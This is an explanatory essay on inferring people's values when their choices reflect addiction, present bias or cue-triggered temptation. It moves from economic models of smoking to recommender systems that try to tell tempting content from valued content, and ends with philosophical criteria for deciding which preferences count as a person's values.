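Suppose a woman has smoked for ten years. She smokes most when she is out drinking, has tried to quit several times, and cuts down a little when her state announces a higher cigarette tax. At least three models can explain this behavior, and they imply different answers about whether she would be better off smoking less.

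### Smoking as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan and her underlying preferences never change. Her past use builds up a stock, S, which changes at the rate

c − dS,

where c is her current use and d is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. A larger stock of past smoking harms her health and makes any given amount of smoking less satisfying. It also makes one more cigarette more attractive. A rational smoker takes all of this into account, so the full price of a cigarette to her is what she pays in the shop plus the value of the future harm.

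A two-year example shows how this works. In each year, smoking c packs a week gives her 12c + cS − c²/2 units of pleasure, and each pack costs 2. Each unit of stock does h units of harm. She starts with no stock, and half of her first-year smoking carries over, so S is ½c₁ in the second year. Nothing follows the second year, so she smokes until another pack is worth only its price, which gives c₂ = 10 + ½c₁. In the first year she also looks ahead:

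c₁ = 10 + ½w(c₂ − h).

Here w is the weight she gives to the second year. Another unit of stock would make that year's smoking more enjoyable by c₂ and cause harm of h. If w = 1 and h = 18, she smokes 8 packs a week in the first year and 14 in the second. The future harm minus the extra enjoyment adds 2 to the full price of a first-year pack.

Suppose the government announces in the first year that it will raise the price by 1 in the second. She cuts her second-year smoking to 12.7 packs. She also cuts her first-year smoking to 7.3 packs, although those packs cost the same as before, because a taste for cigarettes is worth less to her if she will smoke less later. This early cut is the model's best-known prediction, and it distinguishes her from a completely myopic smoker (w = 0), who wouldn't react until the price went up.

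Past use doesn't always lead to more use, because a growing stock also raises the full price. Becker and Murphy show that the habit wins if

(ρ + 2d) × (how much S adds to the pleasure of another cigarette) > (how quickly the marginal harm grows with S),

where ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, as are people for whom the effects of past use fade quickly.

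If a smoking habit is strong enough, there is a threshold above which a person's smoking grows until it settles at a high level, and below which it dwindles to nothing. A stressful year can push someone over the threshold and leave them addicted after the stress has gone. Two people with the same preferences, income and prices could therefore end up as a heavy smoker and a non-smoker. A learner that compared only their current habits would wrongly infer that their values differ.

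The threshold also explains why a rational person might quit "cold turkey", so stopping abruptly is not a sign of a weak will. When smoking one day strongly affects the value of smoking the next, a person who cuts down slowly gives up most of the pleasure but still has the craving.

If this model is right, the learner should conclude that the woman's cigarettes are worth their full price to her, given how much she has already smoked, but not that she is glad she started. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, often because a death or divorce drove them to the habit, but they argue that such people would be even unhappier without it.

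### Cigarettes, milk and announced taxes

Becker and Murphy pointed out that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smokers who ignored the future would have had no reason to respond. In 1994, they and Michael Grossman tested the prediction about prices, using annual cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower when the next year's price was higher. Later researchers found the same pattern for other substances.

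But the method can indicate addiction where there is none. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard version to aggregate data and found that milk, eggs and oranges looked rationally addictive. The usual equation relates this year's consumption to last year's and next year's. If people drink 104 litres of milk one year, 102 the next and 100 the year after, the middle figure is the average of the other two, so past and future consumption both seem to matter. In their simulations, false positives were likely when consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when demand influenced even a small part of the variation in prices.

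The problem may be the equation rather than the theory. An alternative equation that includes past but not future consumption classifies milk as a habit without foresight and cigarettes as a habit with foresight.

Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) raised further problems with the cigarette studies. Smokers could hardly have been reacting to next year's taxes, because states had passed only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year ahead. The original result also reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own long-run trend in smoking.

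They designed a better test, using the months between when a state passed a tax rise and when it took effect. Their smoking data came from US birth records for 1989 to 1996, which list how much each mother smoked and cover about 4 million births a year. An announced price rise of 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect. The effect was about 80% as large when they allowed for state trends. This is good evidence that these women looked ahead, though new mothers have unusual reasons to think about their future smoking.

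Cigarette sales moved in the opposite direction. In California, monthly sales rose from 6.7 to 8.7 packs per person as people stocked up just before a 25-cent tax rise in January 1989, then fell to around 6. A learner that saw only a smoker's purchases might conclude that the announcement of the tax rise had made her smoke more.

The average also hides differences between people. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than others.

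### The same price response from a present-biased smoker

A smoker can look ahead and still be time-inconsistent. Gruber and Köszegi's model keeps Becker and Murphy's stock of past smoking but gives the smoker present bias. In the two-year example, w can then be below 1 because of β.

Suppose β = ½, δ = 1 and each unit of stock does 22 units of harm instead of 18. She still smokes 8 packs in the first year and 14 in the second, because she gives the larger harm half the weight. When the government announces the second-year price rise, she cuts her first-year smoking to 7.7 packs. The consistent smoker cut hers to 7.3. Both pass the test, and only someone with w = 0 would fail it.

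An announced tax is an exclusion restriction, like the scholarship offered to the student, so a learner that knew how habit-forming cigarettes were could estimate w from the size of the response. Over two years, w is the product βδ, so this estimate would not separate β from δ. Gruber and Köszegi note that responses to price rises at several distances in the future could, in principle, separate the two, but their own estimate was too imprecise for this.

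The two models imply very different policies. The present-biased smoker smokes 8 packs a week in the first year but should smoke 5.3 according to her long-run preferences. A tax of 2.33 on each first-year pack, with the revenue returned to her as a lump sum, would bring her down to 5.3. The consistent smoker is already smoking the right amount for her, so the only reason to tax her is the harm she does to other people.

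Gruber and Köszegi quantified this difference. They valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110 and assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early, which comes to $30.45 per pack. One estimate of the harm to other people, excluding second-hand smoke, was 33 cents per pack. For smokers with a β of 0.9 from one month to the next who are fully aware of their bias, the best tax was at least about a dollar per pack, on top of any tax for harm to others.

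This extra tax is less than a tenth of $30.45, the part of the harm that the smoker neglects, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less to restrain her later selves. Naive smokers would need a higher tax. The calculation uses long-run preferences as the standard of welfare. With β = 1 the extra tax would be zero, so the dollar figure depends on the modellers' assumption about β as much as on the smoking data.

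### When a cue takes over

Both of these smokers weigh up every cigarette, though one uses the wrong weights. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts sometimes don't weigh anything up. In a "cold" state, the person chooses sensibly. A cue, such as the smell of smoke or the bar where she usually smokes, can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues, so the hot state becomes more likely as her addiction deepens, and also when she goes to places full of cues.

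While she is in the cold state, she chooses what to do with her time and whether to use the drug. She can expose herself to cues, avoid them, or enter treatment that rules out use altogether. Each option is worth

u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V(lower) + σV(higher)].

Here u is the value of the activity, b is the immediate pleasure of the drug, and V is the value of being less or more addicted next period. The chance that she uses the drug, σ, is 1 if she intends to use it and otherwise is the chance that a cue triggers the hot state.

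Suppose a smoker goes to a bar on 20 evenings and smokes on 14 of them. A learner that assumes softmax choice with α = 1 infers that smoking is worth 0.85 more to her than not smoking, because ln(14/6) = 0.85. But if cues in the bar trigger the hot state 70% of the time, and she never smokes otherwise, she would produce the same record whether a cigarette left her 1 unit worse off or 100. The learner could then use the record to estimate how often the cues trigger the hot state, but would learn nothing about her values.

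Her choices in the cold state are more useful. Suppose an evening at the bar is worth 3 more to her than an evening at home, where she is never tempted, and each evening of smoking leaves her L worse off. If she stays at home when the chance of smoking at the bar is 0.7, then 0.7L must be more than 3, so L is above 4.3. Now suppose the bar removes its cigarette machine, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and she starts going again. Then 0.3L must be less than 3, so the learner can infer that L is between 4.3 and 10. This only works if she knows her own chances of giving in, as Bernheim and Rangel assume.

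However, she may respond to cues without making a mistake. *A cue-theory of consumption* (Laibson, 2001) starts from experiments in which repeatedly pairing a cue with a good eventually makes people want the good more when the cue is present. In its model, the cue raises the benefit of another cigarette, and the smoker responds rationally. She may seem suddenly impatient when a cue appears, and she may pay to avoid cues because they create cravings that leave her worse off whether she satisfies or resists them. So the bar-goer could be choosing correctly every time she lights up, in which case a learner would be wrong to ignore those 14 evenings.

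To decide between the two accounts, the learner needs evidence about how good the cigarette turns out to be. The smoker should get more pleasure or relief from a prompted cigarette than from an unprompted one if the cue raises its value, but not if the cue only triggers use. Bernheim and Rangel rely partly on evidence from neuroscience that the brain can produce a strong urge for a drug without a matching increase in enjoyment. This evidence makes mistakes plausible, but it doesn't show which of a particular smoker's cigarettes were mistakes.

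*A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* offers a less extreme version, in which a cue gives a "hot" self more weight in the decision. It also covers choices unrelated to drugs, such as giving to charity after seeing a picture of a starving child. Few people would say that such a donation reveals nothing about the donor's values, so treating the cold state's preferences as the true ones is a further assumption that needs its own defence.

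### Evidence that separates the models

Since all three kinds of smoker can look ahead, a response to announced prices won't settle the matter. In the cue model, a woman who expects dearer cigarettes has more reason to avoid the bar, because each lapse will cost her more. Other evidence is more informative:

| Evidence | Rational addiction | Time-inconsistent addiction | Cue-triggered addiction |
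|---|---|---|---|
| Announced price rise | She cuts down early | She cuts down early | She plans less smoking and avoids cues, but still smokes when triggered |
| Failed attempts to quit | She is looking for a method that suits her | If naive, she keeps underestimating how hard it will be | She relapses mainly around cues |
| A fine for each cigarette | She doesn't want one | She wants one if she is sophisticated | A fine doesn't stop her in the hot state |
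| A chance to pay to avoid cues | She has no reason to pay | She pays only if cues make smoking more immediate | She pays if lapses are costly enough |
| What her smoking implies | It is worth its full price, given her past use | She smokes more than her long-run preferences favour | Little, unless she planned it |

Smokers often try to quit, but these attempts are ambiguous evidence of what they prefer. According to figures that Gruber and Köszegi cite, the average American smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy argue that rational smokers would behave this way because stopping is painful at first. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, until she finds something that makes it bearable. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but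 can't. Gruber and Köszegi reply that it seems implausible for smokers to learn so slowly.

Forecasts are better evidence, because a rational person may often fail to quit but shouldn't be systematically wrong about how often. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue, so their forecasts were almost useless for predicting who would quit. These errors are hard to reconcile with rational addiction, but they could come from either naivety about present bias or ignorance of how cues would affect the smokers. Teenagers may also be worse forecasters than adults.

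Paid commitments help only if the learner looks at what the person is buying. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking more unpleasant. A time-consistent smoker might well buy nicotine gum, but she would have no reason to tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette above her daily limit, as smokers did in one experiment.

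A large enough fine would stop a present-biased smoker, because she still compares costs and benefits, but someone in Bernheim and Rangel's hot state would break her resolution and pay the fine. So if fines fail but a change of surroundings works, that supports the cue model. American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam are a suggestive case, since Becker and Murphy report that most ended their addiction after returning home. But they left the war as well as the places where they had used drugs, so lower stress would explain their recovery equally well. A cleaner test would vary the cues at random while holding stress, prices and availability constant.

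### An experiment on social media

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) combined several of these tests in one randomised experiment. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues studied use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day.

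Some participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use of these apps over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group during those three weeks, 19 minutes less in the next three, and 12 minutes less in the three after that. The reductions continued after the bonus ended, which suggests that earlier use had been increasing later use, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

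Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. A rational addict would have started cutting down straight away, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Participants cut down only a little, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are largely inattentive to habit formation. The pregnant smokers had responded to announced taxes, so how far people look ahead may depend on the habit. Most people know that cigarettes are addictive, but fewer may think of their phones that way.

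Other participants could set daily time limits for their own apps. They reduced their use by 22 minutes a day on average without being paid to, which suggests self-control problems. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps, so they were probably only partly aware of these problems, and the effect of the limits probably understates how large the problems are.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all of these results and calculated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. In the model, use was 31% lower, a drop of roughly three-quarters of an hour a day. This drop is larger than the effect of the limits partly because habit amplifies the effect of temptation. If temptation directly adds 30 minutes a day, and a third of any change in use carries over to the next three-week period (about the proportion that persisted after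 the bonus ended), the total effect builds up to 30/(1 − ⅓) = 45 minutes a day.

The experiment is strong evidence that habit and self-control both matter. The 31% estimate is less certain, because it depends on the model as well as the data. The participants were volunteers, many people were stuck at home during the pandemic, and some participants may have set limits because the researchers seemed to want them to. The experiment also wasn't designed to separate present bias from cues. A notification could trigger use in a hot state, and a time limit would reduce that use too.

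Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to these results in a policy brief after *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. They attribute about a third of participants' social media use to self-control problems made worse by habit, and recommend policies that help people follow their own long-run preferences. A platform that infers preferences from use would count that third as evidence of what people like.

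But the learner can't correct for this by subtracting 31% from everyone's total, because that figure is an average. Everyone might overuse the apps somewhat, or some people might overuse them badly and others not at all. To tell how much a particular user overuses them, the learner would have to observe how she responds to limits and temporary bonuses, and whether her use stays lower afterwards.

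## Separating temptation from value in recommender systems

A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or films each person sees, mostly learns from engagement (clicks, likes and viewing time). Someone may watch a video because she values it or because she can't resist it, and her viewing record can look the same in both cases.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform's only aim is to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than the pursuit of profit.

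### More viewing, less value

The user in the model watches one video after another. While she is interested, each video is worth v to her on average, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Each video also takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. With probability p, a video appeals to her impulsive side, and she starts the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

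She stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each leaves her v − W better off. After that she would rather leave, but she watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Her averages for a whole visit are therefore

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Her reflective side foresees this and doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1:

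| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes each double her viewing from 5 videos to 10, but one doubles the value of her visit and the other halves it. A platform that measures only the length of her visits can't tell the two changes apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, her viewing rises to 15 videos. At that point the visit is worth nothing to her, and then she abruptly quits.

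Removing all moreish videos would also be a mistake if they tend to be better. If v rises from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1, her visit is worth most, about 11.5, when p is 0.55. Viewing time peaks when p is 0.94, where the visit is again worth nothing.

Engagement can mislead even when nobody gives in to temptation. If watching each video subtracts 1 from its value, ten instructional videos worth 1.5 each give a viewer a net value of 5, while five worth 3 each give her 10. The longer series produces more viewing because she takes longer to learn what she wanted to know.

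Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell which kind of content a platform has. If many people leave right after a reminder to take a break, they were probably watching on impulse. A platform can also track both how many people visit and how long they stay, since moreish content lengthens visits but drives some people away. If surveys show that satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, that would suggest the content is valuable but moreish.

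These proposals come from theory rather than user data. The model also assumes that people open the app only after reflection, so it doesn't describe someone who opens it without thinking whenever she waits for a bus.

### What return visits can reveal

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for impulsive visits too. They assume that moreish content draws people back strongly but briefly, while valuable content has a longer-lasting effect. A user's rate of visits at any moment is

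μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)],

where μ is her basic rate, the sum covers her past visits, and s is the time since each one. The number α₁ is how many extra visits the moreishness of a past visit triggers directly, and α₂ is how many its value triggers. The effect of moreishness fades at the rate β₁, which is faster than β₂, the rate for value.

Suppose β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, with time in days. A moreish visit has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful one has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, so counting returns would make them look equally good. But after the first day, the moreish visit triggers only 0.04 more visits, compared with 0.15 for the useful one. By comparing when the user returns after visits with different content, the learner can estimate how long each kind of content keeps drawing her back. It then recommends content with a longer-lasting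 effect.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and the content varies enough. The proof also requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. This condition is hard to meet because real recommenders keep adjusting to each visit.

They tested the method only on simulated users. One test used about a million visits by a single user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. They suggest pooling the data of similar users, though this would blur the differences between them. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method estimated both what the user found moreish and what she valued very poorly.

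The bigger problem is that the method only separates fast effects from slow ones, and it assumes that the slow ones reflect value. Habits can also have slow effects. In the digital addiction experiment, past use affected later use for weeks, and this method would count such a habit as value. It could also undervalue a video that teaches someone to fix a tap, because she then has no reason to come back.

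Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention go together on real platforms. Return visits are therefore a reasonable signal of value on average, but a weak one for the people with the worst habits. Maximising the number of visits would not solve this, since moreish content can also increase visits.

### Competing with what else she could do

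Knowing what someone values still doesn't settle what to recommend, because she may not choose it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one author ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

In their model, each item has an "enrichment", which is what the user gains from it, and a separate temptation. She chooses the option with the highest score, where

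score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation,

and c is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options include something off the platform, and the platform doesn't know exactly what. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, each time, the item that maximises

P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

Suppose c is ¼ and the scores of her alternatives are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The last two columns show how much enrichment she can expect if her alternatives are poor (an average of 2) or good (an average of 8).

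| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Chance she picks it | Poor alternatives | Good alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long epic | 10 | 0 | 0.6% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Popular documentary | 7 | 5 | 69% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The platform should recommend the documentary if she would otherwise scroll through gossip. If she would otherwise revise for an exam, it should recommend the epic, because she will almost certainly ignore it and go back to revising. Adding the cat videos to either recommendation would make her worse off, since she would watch them instead.

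The platform estimates enrichment and temptation by combining people's choices with their ratings. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The estimates depend on how much more. Suppose a cat video has a choice score of 7.75 and a rating score of 3.25. If the weight on enrichment is ¼ in choices and ¾ in ratings, the video's enrichment is 1. If ratings reflect enrichment alone, its enrichment is 3.25. The platform also has to ask people how enriching their alternatives are, and they may describe what they wish they would do rather than what they would actually do.

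Anwar and colleagues tested the method with data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The data don't include the recommendations people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices and assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings. Their method beat recommenders that used only ratings or only clicks. But the simulated viewers behaved as the method assumes people do, so the result is weak evidence about real viewers.

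There is better evidence for the underlying conflict. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of an online DVD service which found that the films people added to their queues differed from the ones they watched first. They also cite a Twitter study in which users were more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions when political tweets were selected by their stated preferences rather than by engagement. The Twitter result suggests that stated preferences can improve a real feed. The DVD result is harder to interpret, because a queue full of serious films may show what people value or only what they want to be seen watching.

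### Feedback that temptation distorts less

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) proves that the type of feedback can matter more than the amount. If temptation works as Gul and Pesendorfer describe, no number of choices between items will reveal which menus a person would prefer before temptation sets in, but asking her to compare menus in advance will.

The number of comparisons needed to learn a user's preferences over all menus of n items grows no faster than n² log n, or n log n if an approximation is enough. For 100 items, that is about 66,000 or 660 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. A platform could therefore ask whether a user wants a feed with or without celebrity gossip, but it could not ask about everything in its library. The result also assumes that the user correctly foresees her temptation. A naive user would see no advantage in the feed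 without gossip.

Milli also studied a signal that platforms already collect, the "don't show me this" button. People rarely press it, but when they do, it is strong evidence that they don't value the post. The platform can use these cases to learn what more common behaviour means. Suppose people finish 60% of all videos and 60% of those they reject with the button, but like 10% of all videos and only 1% of the rejected ones. Liking a video is then good evidence that someone values it, while finishing it is little evidence either way.

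Milli applied this approach to data from millions of Twitter users and judged the results qualitatively, by how well they matched a sensible notion of value. This test at least uses real behaviour, but it doesn't show that users would be better off with the resulting feed.

The button may also miss temptation almost entirely, because someone absorbed in a video doesn't want to press it. If people mostly reject posts that bore or offend them, the platform will learn to remove those posts and keep showing the tempting ones.

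### Asking people what they will like

A platform could instead ask people about specific items before they choose. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how useful such answers are. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens asked members whether they had seen a film and, if not, how they expected to rate it. Members made 26,020 guesses. In 551 of these cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

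Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with three models they trained. The first uses patterns of taste across many people's ratings (matrix factorisation), the second uses the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combines all the forecasts with other information about the film and the member. The last column of the table shows how often each forecast put two films in the same order as the member's later ratings.

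| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Adding the member's guess to the combined model reduced its mean squared error by 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 39%. People therefore know things about their own tastes that their past ratings don't reveal. However, the difference between members and the trained models in ranking films was not statistically significant.

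The result doesn't seem to be explained by members rating films to match their earlier guesses, because the correlation was still 0.69 when they rated the film at least 30 days after guessing. In another 238 cases, members had rated a film at least a month before saying they hadn't seen it. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses couldn't have influenced. The two simpler trained models did slightly better here (0.70 and 0.73), probably because these were mostly well-known films and the members had rated a great many others.

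This is good evidence for asking people directly how much they will enjoy something. Members' guesses were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the errors nearly cancelled out, averaging only 0.02 stars. People in the work experiments, by contrast, tended to overestimate how many tasks they would choose to do. But forecasting enjoyment is different from forecasting self-control. Someone can correctly predict that she will give a film four stars and still regret staying up until two to watch it. In the model of the video viewer, the platform can learn something about v from a rating, but little about p or W.

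The sample also leaves out most of the films that people only aspire to watch. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they expected to give one. The members' lead remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, but no adjustment can show how someone would have rated a film she never watched. MovieLens members are also enthusiasts, so other people may forecast less well.

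Members' guesses are also hard to collect. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and their earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the film in question. A platform would do best to save its questions for items it has little data on, because the members' advantage over matrix factorisation was larger for films with few ratings.

To measure temptation, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the platform ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with what they do. If a user wants to watch 5 videos and watches 14 on average, the extra 9 imply a p of 0.9. But if she says 2 because it sounds more respectable, the platform will overestimate her temptation and may cut off viewing she values. The platform could check for this error by giving randomly chosen users a feed that stops at their stated limit and asking them some weeks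 later whether they want to keep it.

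## Deciding which preferences to treat as the person's values

Suppose a learner has worked out everything about one smoker. A cigarette gives her 8 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm the next day, with β = ½ and δ = 1. She plans every Sunday to quit but still smokes every day, because a cigarette later in the week is worth −1 to her on Sunday and 3 when she can light it. The learner can predict all of this and still not know whether to help her quit.

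Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give reasons to trust both the choice a person makes in advance and the conflicting one she makes on the day. When she chooses in advance, she is far enough from the temptation to avoid whatever causes lapses. But she may also think too abstractly about what the reward is worth, which she can feel on the day. Her choices alone can't settle which is right, and asking her which should count wouldn't help. A smoker, for example, would have to answer before the cigarette was in front of her, so her answer would be one more choice made from a distance.

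If a person's patience varied at random and she allowed for it, as the borrowers in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* do, we wouldn't have to choose which of her preferences to treat as her values, because she would have only one set.

### Long-run preferences

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a day 0 on which the person has nothing to decide and, with δ = 1, weights all later days equally. From that day's perspective, each cigarette is worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the smoker should quit today. They think this is the natural standard for self-control problems, in which people repeatedly pursue immediate gratification, because it reflects how a fully informed person would want to behave in the future.

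Critics ask why this distant self's preferences should take priority. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) quotes critics including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who find it odd for a planner to keep protecting the interests of former selves who no longer exist. The self on day 0 also never has to resist a craving.

The long-run standard does count the craving, though, because it gives full weight to both today's discomfort and tomorrow's harm. The objection is stronger if the smoker misjudges the craving from a distance. If a cigarette really brings 12 units of pleasure and relief, but on Sunday she imagines only 8, then smoking is worth a net 2 units to her even by the long-run standard. A learner could look for this error by asking her afterwards how good the cigarettes were, but her answers wouldn't show how much weight tomorrow deserves.

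### Improvement for every self

Another approach treats each day's self as a separate person, and counts a change as an improvement only if all the selves prefer it. Economists call the harm that one self does to another an "internality", by analogy with the externalities that people impose on each other (Rasmusen, 2012).

Suppose a person can either never smoke or smoke every day for T days. If she never smokes, today's self gives up 3 but gains 1 from each of the T − 1 later cigarettes she avoids, so she is better off if T is at least 5. Every later self is also better off, and prefers never smoking, because she escapes the harm from the day before.

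Caliendo and Findley prove a similar result for a person who can pick a fruit now or leave it to ripen for a day. With β = 0.4 and ripe fruit twice as good as unripe, she always picks it too early. If the tree lasts for three periods or more, all her selves would prefer a commitment to wait. If ripe fruit is only a third better, the tree must last for at least six periods. A longer horizon makes commitment more attractive because each self loses more from the impatience of the others.

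This partly answers the complaint that the long-run standard sacrifices later selves to an earlier one. But Caliendo and Findley assume that the person foresees her own lapses. A naive smoker expects to quit tomorrow, so she thinks she would lose 3 and gain nothing by committing to quit today. To conclude that the commitment benefits her, the learner has to judge it by what she will actually do instead of what she expects to do.

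The result can also depend on how much later selves value past pleasures. Suppose all the harm arrives after the last of 20 days, which is closer to how smoking works. If each self gives past pleasures half weight, as she does future ones, every self still prefers never having smoked. If each gives past pleasures full weight, every self from the sixth day on is glad she smoked. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices can't reveal this weight, because nobody can choose her past.

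This criterion can't rule out one last cigarette, even when the harm arrives the next day. Today's self would rather smoke once and then quit than quit now, but tomorrow's self would suffer the harm, so neither plan is better for both. O'Donoghue and Rabin reject the criterion as too strong because it often fails to rank two plans when virtually every self prefers one and a single self prefers the other.

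The result of counting selves depends on what is counted. From most points in time, the smoker prefers to quit, but Bernheim and Rangel note that counting the choices people face most often might favour the short-run view. The smoker, for example, resolves to quit once a week but smokes seven times.

### Relying on choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is timed or presented. The learner therefore doesn't have to decide which of the person's selves to favor. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that any other rule that never places an available option above the one the person chose ranks fewer pairs of options.

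For a beta-delta discounter who foresees her later choices, they work out exactly when one plan beats another. Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the rewards on successive days, none of them below zero. Two sums matter:

U = u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

U is a plan's value to her on the first day, and W is its value when β is applied again for each further day. Plan X is better than plan Y only if X's W is greater than Y's U. The test is this strict because the rule covers every possible sequence of decisions, including those in which a first step towards X would let her later self spoil it.

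Suppose an ordinary day is worth 10 to the smoker, and she is deciding whether to smoke one cigarette tomorrow. If she refuses it, her three days are worth 10, 10 and 10, so W = 17.5 and U = 20. If she smokes it, they are worth 10, 18 and 0, so W and U are both 19. Neither plan is better, because the W for refusing (17.5) is below the U for smoking (19), and the W for smoking (19) is below the U for refusing (20). If the cigarette were stale and gave a pleasure of only 4, the U for smoking would be 17. That is below 17.5, so refusing would be better. She would turn down the stale cigarette whether she decided today or tomorrow.

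The rule therefore doesn't rank the plans the smoker is torn between, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that it may give little guidance on long-term decisions, such as saving for retirement. They suggest making it rank more options by excluding choices people make with faulty information. In their account of addiction, cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so the learner should ignore what an addict chooses near cues and rely on commitments she makes away from them. That would favour quitting, but only if cues cause mistakes in the smoker's case.

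They also consider keeping only choices that settle a whole plan at once. Under this rule, if someone can divide a budget smoothly over time, the best plan is the one she likes most at the very first moment. For the smoker, that plan is one last cigarette today and none from tomorrow. This is close to the long-run answer, provided the first moment stays fixed. An assistant that restarted the calculation every morning would allow her one cigarette every day.

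### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. Brown (2026) explains in *Recommended Selves* that, for Frankfurt, someone who acts on a desire she reflectively endorses is acting on her own will, while an addict who tries to quit and fails is estranged from himself. On this view, if a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, her values favor quitting.

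Two people with the same β and the same smoking habit can therefore have different values. One may regret every cigarette, while the other may have thought about the harm and decided she would rather enjoy today. Reflection doesn't always lead people to favour patience. Brown describes a lawyer who dutifully goes to work every day in a career she chose to please her parents, but truly wants to paint. An observer could find her choices perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what she values.

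Reflection can create the desire it is meant to uncover. Brown imagines that the lawyer became frustrated only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. A learner that asks the smoker what kind of person she wants to be may also influence her answer. Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires, but argues that they still need to know themselves to construct ones they can live with. That seems right, though it means a learner should give more weight to an answer the smoker repeats in different moods than to one she gives only once.

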